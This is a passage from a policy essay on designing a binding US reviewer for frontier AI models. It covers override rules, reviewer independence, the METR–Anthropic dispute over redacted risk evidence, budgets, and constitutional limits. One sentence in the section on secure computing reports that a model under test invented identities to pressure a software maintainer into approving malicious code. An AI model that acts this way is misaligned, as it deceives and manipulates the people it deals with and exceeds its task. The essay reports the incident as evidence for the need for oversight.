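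The law should also treat silence as a decision. If a private verifier or CAISI reports a serious danger and the secretary does nothing, the model stays on sale just as if the secretary had overruled the report. Requiring a signed answer within two weeks would at least identify who was responsible. The two safety boards' statutes already require such answers, but with longer deadlines.

### Tests, conditions and expiry

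Three of the committee's four tests would transfer fairly well to AI. The decision-maker would have to find that no safer form of release could serve the model's main purpose, that the benefits clearly outweighed the danger, and that the developer had cooperated honestly and not already published the weights. The fourth test, national significance, would exclude almost no frontier models.

The second test should compare an override with release under the reviewer's conditions, rather than with no release. Take the earlier example of a model with $10 billion of benefits and a possible $1 trillion accident. Compared with no release, releasing it freely is worthwhile if the chance of the accident is below 1%. But suppose the reviewer's conditions would remove almost all of the risk and keep $8 billion of the benefits. Because the developer could have accepted those conditions, the override gains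 only $2 billion and is worthwhile only if the chance of the accident is below 0.2%. A committee that compared the override with no release would tolerate five times as much risk.

Each override should specify the users and purposes it covers, the safeguards that remain in force, and the official who will enforce them. An emergency override might last 30 days, and a full override, granted after a hearing, might last six months. Renewal should require new evidence that the need continues.

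An expiry date would be useless once a developer had published a model's weights. Congress could therefore exclude such releases from emergency overrides and require six of seven votes after a hearing.

### National security and the courts

Almost any frontier model has some bearing on national security, so an exemption like section 7(j) could leave the rest of an AI law with little effect. Congress could prevent this by separating government use from public release. If the Pentagon needs a model to defend its networks, an override can allow that use without allowing the model's sale to the public, which the Pentagon's need doesn't justify.

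Public release would sometimes have a security purpose too, as in the hospital example. The finding should then have to identify the threat, explain why limited access for vetted defenders would not be enough, and compare the gain with the danger the reviewer found. The public could read a summary, while selected members of Congress and a judge could see the classified details. The Congressional Research Service has suggested that Congress consider defining "national security" for species exemptions, and Congress could define the term in an AI law from the start.

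Courts often, but not always, decline to question the executive's factual claims about security. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally blacklisted Anthropic. She wrote that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for retaliating against critics, according to *Judge Says Pentagon Illegally Blacklisted Anthropic* (Ahmadi, 2026). That case concerned the punishment of a company, but an override would usually favour the company. Members of the public would then be the ones with a reason to sue, and they might struggle to prove that a model had put them in particular danger. The statute would therefore need to name someone who could sue, such as a state attorney general.

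The statute should also name one court, to avoid a repeat of the Gulf dispute over where to sue, and set a short deadline for a ruling. Judges would check whether the official had answered the adverse finding, applied the statutory tests and relied on real evidence, without having to redo the reviewer's testing. They would also need to be able to examine the security finding itself. Otherwise the problem Kranz raises about section 7(j) would recur, since it is hard to see what a court could usefully order if the committee had to grant the exemption again.

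## Whether the reviewer could be independent, competent and legally able to bind

A law can set a careful standard, a deadline and strict limits on overrides and still fail because nobody trusts the reviewer. Trust depends partly on three kinds of independence. The reviewer should not depend on the companies it examines, officials should not be able to punish it for conclusions they dislike, and it should be able to get evidence and publish its conclusions without the developer's permission. CAISI, for example, gets its money from Congress rather than AI companies, but political appointees control its leadership and developers control what it sees.

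### Ties to the companies

Federal law makes it a crime for FDA advisers to take part in a matter that affects their own finances. The agency can waive the rule when its need for an adviser's expertise outweighs the conflict of interest, and it publishes the waivers. In a 2014 study of committee votes, Genevieve Kanter found that advisers with financial ties only to the company seeking approval were more likely to vote for its product. Advisers with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias.

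An AI institute would need similar rules, because most people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a company that makes one. In her review for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan called a revolving door between CAISI and the companies close to unavoidable. OpenAI's blueprint proposes faster hiring and tours of duty for industry experts, but she found no rules in it on recusal or on how soon an evaluator may return to a company. Recusal is practical if it is narrow, because there are about five frontier developers and an engineer who still owns shares in one could work on the other four.

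Khan also objected to joint work on test methods. The developers would supply some of the data behind CAISI's measures of dangerous progress, and she argued that whoever defines such a benchmark decides what counts as dangerous, regardless of the statute. She accepted that CAISI needs industry's knowledge, but wanted it to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and decide the final wording itself. Without these safeguards, she thought, CAISI would give government approval to the industry's preferences, which would be worse than having a more modest institute.

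### Control by officials

CAISI has had three heads since April 2026. The first lost the job within days. The second, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, although a Commerce Department official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been acting head since then. The administration has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

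In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) quoted critics who feared that officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and money. Both groups could be right. The White House task force under Jay Clayton has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026), so the arrangement may change again early in 2027.

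Older expert bodies have similar weaknesses. The Fish and Wildlife Service answers to the Interior secretary, whose department stopped the Service's biologists from publishing their pesticide findings in 2017. The National Marine Fisheries Service, like CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department.

The clearest warning comes from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, whose vaccine recommendations to the government affect what insurers must cover. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, dismissed all 17 members and named eight replacements two days later. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. In March 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts, Brian Murphy, found that the new committee probably violated the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires a fair balance of views. He suspended the appointments of 13 members and the new committee's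 votes.

That ruling was preliminary and open to appeal, and it did not reinstate the dismissed members. The judge had a legal standard for who could join the committee, but the law put few limits on the secretary's power to dismiss all its members. A statute for an AI reviewer could set fixed terms, qualifications and permitted reasons for dismissal.

Even those protections may not stop a president from dismissing members. In 2025 the Supreme Court repeatedly let President Trump keep dismissed members of independent commissions out of office while they challenged their dismissals, although the statutes required him to have cause. Congress might protect the reviewer better with rules that still apply after its members are replaced, such as a duty to publish each finding with the names of the scientists who reached it.

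### The dispute between METR and Anthropic

Even a reviewer that nobody can dismiss needs evidence. A November 2026 disagreement between Anthropic and METR, the private evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, shows what can happen when the developer controls publication.

The dispute concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for such acceleration, which the company can meet through progress it has observed or progress it expects. Anthropic wrote this threshold itself, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an update to it. In May, METR (2026) had already found that the previous edition, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey it cited provided little evidence about the overall risk.

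The public version of the August report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with a private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

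METR published its objections on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR separately estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

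Readers cannot check that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, since many people who worry about rapid AI progress would not want rivals to copy the methods behind it. But Anthropic also decided which evidence the public could see in a dispute about its own report.

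On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Nothing public shows that METR's criticism prompted the statement. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) had reported new AI safety text in an amended filing two days before METR published. The statement also did not resolve METR's doubt, which was about models that existed in July.

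Nobody had the authority to settle that question. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, may ask for an outside review of the risk report, but Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* in August that the trust had not done so. The FDA's scientists have a written procedure for disputes with their managers, although the Federation of American Scientists noted that each FDA centre can decide whether to adopt the recommended practices.

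METR's terms have improved. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of an October review of another part of the same report, but it redacted nothing, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate.

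A company can reduce a reviewer's access after granting it. Midway through METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR took no payment, but acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

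The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that such an arrangement is close to worthless as a check, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and thought the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Calling the arrangement close to worthless goes too far, since METR publicly contradicted Anthropic twice in six months. But Gyges is right that METR could not have made Anthropic correct the report or slow down.

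In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objected to auditing itself. She argued that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for companies to make claims an auditor can cleanly verify. She concluded that outsiders need to see the evidence as well as an evaluator's judgement. A statute could not require companies to publish everything, since some evidence would help attackers or competitors, but it could let a few officials with security clearances read the full record, overrule unjustified redactions and state publicly whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusion.

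### Money, staff and secure computing

The two government institutes differ most in their resources:

| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Leadership | Acting head since July 2026 | Civil servants |
| Yearly budget | $10 million | About $80 million |
| Basis in statute | None | None |
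| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Publication | Has stopped publishing model evaluations | Publishes research and selected evaluations |

The figure for the American budget comes from ABC News, which put it at about one-eighth of the British one. Even Third Way's higher figure of $15 million is much less than a private evaluator can raise. In August, METR announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, seven times CAISI's annual allocation, although donors may pay these over several years.

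Pay limits whom an institute can hire. The standard federal pay scale stops just under $200,000, and the British institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. Khan noted that the hiring powers OpenAI wants for CAISI would speed up recruitment but not close this gap. An institute can still attract people who want public service or unusual access, as the British one has, but it will probably keep losing some of them to the companies.

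Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so computing is less of an obstacle than secrecy. Tests for biological and nuclear dangers may need classified information from other departments, and arranging access to it could be harder than arranging the tests. Khan thought that the necessary clearances and data-sharing arrangements did not yet exist in usable form.

A reviewer that holds companies' secrets is also an attractive target for attackers. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to public models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by accident. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. The British institute has had trouble with the models it tests. During one test, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into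 approving malicious code, according to Bot Mutiny, though the institute's investigations found no evidence of real-world harm. A law that forces developers to hand over weights should therefore fund the reviewer's security first, or have the reviewer test models on the developer's machines.

### What CAISI can require now, and what Congress would have to add

CAISI cannot bind anyone today. The Commerce Department created it, and it tests models under agreements that companies may end. A 2023 Biden administration order used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers report safety tests, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A different part of the Commerce Department holds its export-control powers. A court would be very unlikely to interpret NIST's general duty to develop standards as including a power to license.

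In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Jay Obernolte that would put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This would make CAISI harder to abolish. To make its findings bind, Congress would also have to:

- let it demand models, records and staff interviews, with penalties for refusal;
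- define the adverse finding and forbid release, or certain kinds of release, after one;
- protect its budget and require it to publish its conclusions;
- decide which official can review a finding.

Whether the reviewer could legally bind is a constitutional question. Under the Appointments Clause, people who exercise significant federal power must be officers of the United States. The president appoints the most senior officers with the Senate's consent, and an officer at that level must supervise the rest. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a senior officer must be able to review patent judges' final decisions.

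In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court applied the same principle to an expert panel. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends medical services such as cancer screening, and insurers must cover the ones it rates highly. The Court upheld this system 6–3 because the health secretary can dismiss the panel's members at will and block their recommendations before they take effect.

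A group of AI scientists whose finding no official could reverse would therefore probably be unlawful. This creates a conflict between a consultation law's aims of independence and binding force, because the more legal force the experts' finding has, the more control a political appointee must have over it. The reactor safeguards committee can be fairly independent partly because it only advises.

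Congress could reduce the conflict in two ways. It could put a Senate-confirmed director in charge of the institute and make the director's findings final, though the president could probably dismiss the director. Or it could let a finding take effect automatically unless a named official reverses it in writing within, say, 14 days. That would give the official the control *Braidwood* seems to require.

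### Attaching consultation to federal decisions

The president could require some consultation without Congress, because federal agencies already buy and use a great deal of AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office told them to test "high-impact" AI before using it, but left the testing to each agency and allowed waivers. An executive order could require agencies to consult CAISI instead, and to explain in writing any decision to buy a model CAISI had warned against.

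Such an order would be weaker than section 7 of the Endangered Species Act. Outsiders usually cannot sue to enforce an executive order, and the next president could revoke it. The order would also leave the developer free to sell the same model to other customers. The government might try to go further by refusing to buy anything from a company that releases a model against CAISI's advice. But in 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government may not use funding to control what recipients say outside the programme it funds. Courts have also been wary of presidents who use procurement to pursue wider policies, and several blocked President Biden's vaccine requirement for contractors' employees. A condition that applied only to the model the government is buying would be much easier to defend.

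Other federal decisions could also trigger consultation, such as granting an export licence or leasing public land for a data centre, but their connection to deployment is looser. Developers may train dozens of models in a data centre over its life, and nobody could assess those models when the government signs the lease.

### Challenging a finding in court

Whether a developer could sue over an adverse finding would depend on the finding's legal effect. The ranchers in *Bennett v. Spear* could sue because the biological opinion had legal force, but courts generally refuse to review advisory reports. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a company might therefore lose customers because of a mistaken CAISI report and be unable to have a court correct it. A binding finding would harm the company more but would also give it a right to sue.

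Judges would probably defer to the institute's technical predictions if it explained them. In 1983 the Supreme Court told lower courts to be especially deferential to an agency's predictions at the frontiers of science. After *Loper Bright*, judges would not defer to the institute's reading of the statute, so a developer would have a better chance arguing that the institute had misread "catastrophic risk" than that it had run a poor test.

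Secret evidence would cause more difficulty. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged a presidential order to sell wind farms near a naval site. A federal appeals court ruled that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond before it lost its property. A developer would presumably have the same right, though Anthropic's account of the June 2026 directive suggests that Anthropic did not get it. An emergency order could come before a hearing if the hearing followed quickly.

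### Publishing weights as speech

A ban on publishing weights could also face a free-speech challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, another appeals court upheld an order against posting software that unlocked DVDs because the order targeted what the code did, not what it expressed. Weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as a programmer reads code, so the case for protecting them is probably weaker. But researchers publish and study them, and no appeals court appears to have settled the question.

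If weights count as speech, a rule that requires approval before publication looks like a prior restraint, which American courts distrust more than punishment afterwards. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) held that a film censor must go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof, and that any ban before the judge decides must be brief. An ordinary licence puts the burden on the applicant instead. To be safe, Congress could write a separate rule for weights that requires the government to seek a court order within days and prove the danger.

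The government has occasionally won such cases. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after others published similar information. A rival's open model could make an AI order pointless in the same way.

A closed model raises fewer problems, because an order to suspend it regulates a commercial service. The developer might still argue that the model's answers are speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to accept that argument at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Under any of these theories, a rule about help with pathogens would be far easier to defend than one about a model's political opinions.

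### Private evaluators with public power

Most of the current bills rely on private verifiers. Since *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court has objected to laws that let private companies regulate their competitors. But it allows private bodies to help an agency as long as the agency makes the final decision. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a telephone subsidy that a private company helps run, because the company makes recommendations and the Federal Communications Commission decides.

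The July FRONTIER Act fits that pattern, since it leaves the decision to the Commerce Secretary. Maria Cantwell's plan comes closer to being unconstitutional. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that developers not release a covered model until an independent audit confirms that it meets federal standards. If the auditor were private and its refusal final, a company would in effect hold the power to license. A right of appeal to NIST would probably solve the constitutional problem.

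It would not make the auditor independent of the company that pays for the audit. Khan suggested rotating auditors or having someone other than the developer choose them. Aviation is a cautionary example. The Federal Aviation Administration lets Boeing employees do much of its certification work, and Congress tightened the agency's supervision of them in 2020 after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people.

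### The British institute's position

The UK institute has more money and steadier leadership than CAISI, but no more legal authority. It belongs to a ministry that also promotes the AI industry, and in 2025 the prime minister made the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, his adviser on AI. But British civil servants have some protection from politics. The law requires departments to appoint them on merit through open competition, and ministers do not normally dismiss them individually.

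Parliament could give the institute binding powers more easily than Congress could give them to CAISI, because British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. They can only declare that it violates human rights, including free expression. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models, but the institute still relies on their consent. Its main difficulty would be enforcing its decisions abroad, because most of these companies are American. A British order could keep a model from customers in Britain, and a company that wanted to sell there might delay the model's release everywhere. But if the company published the weights from California, people in Britain could download them within hours.
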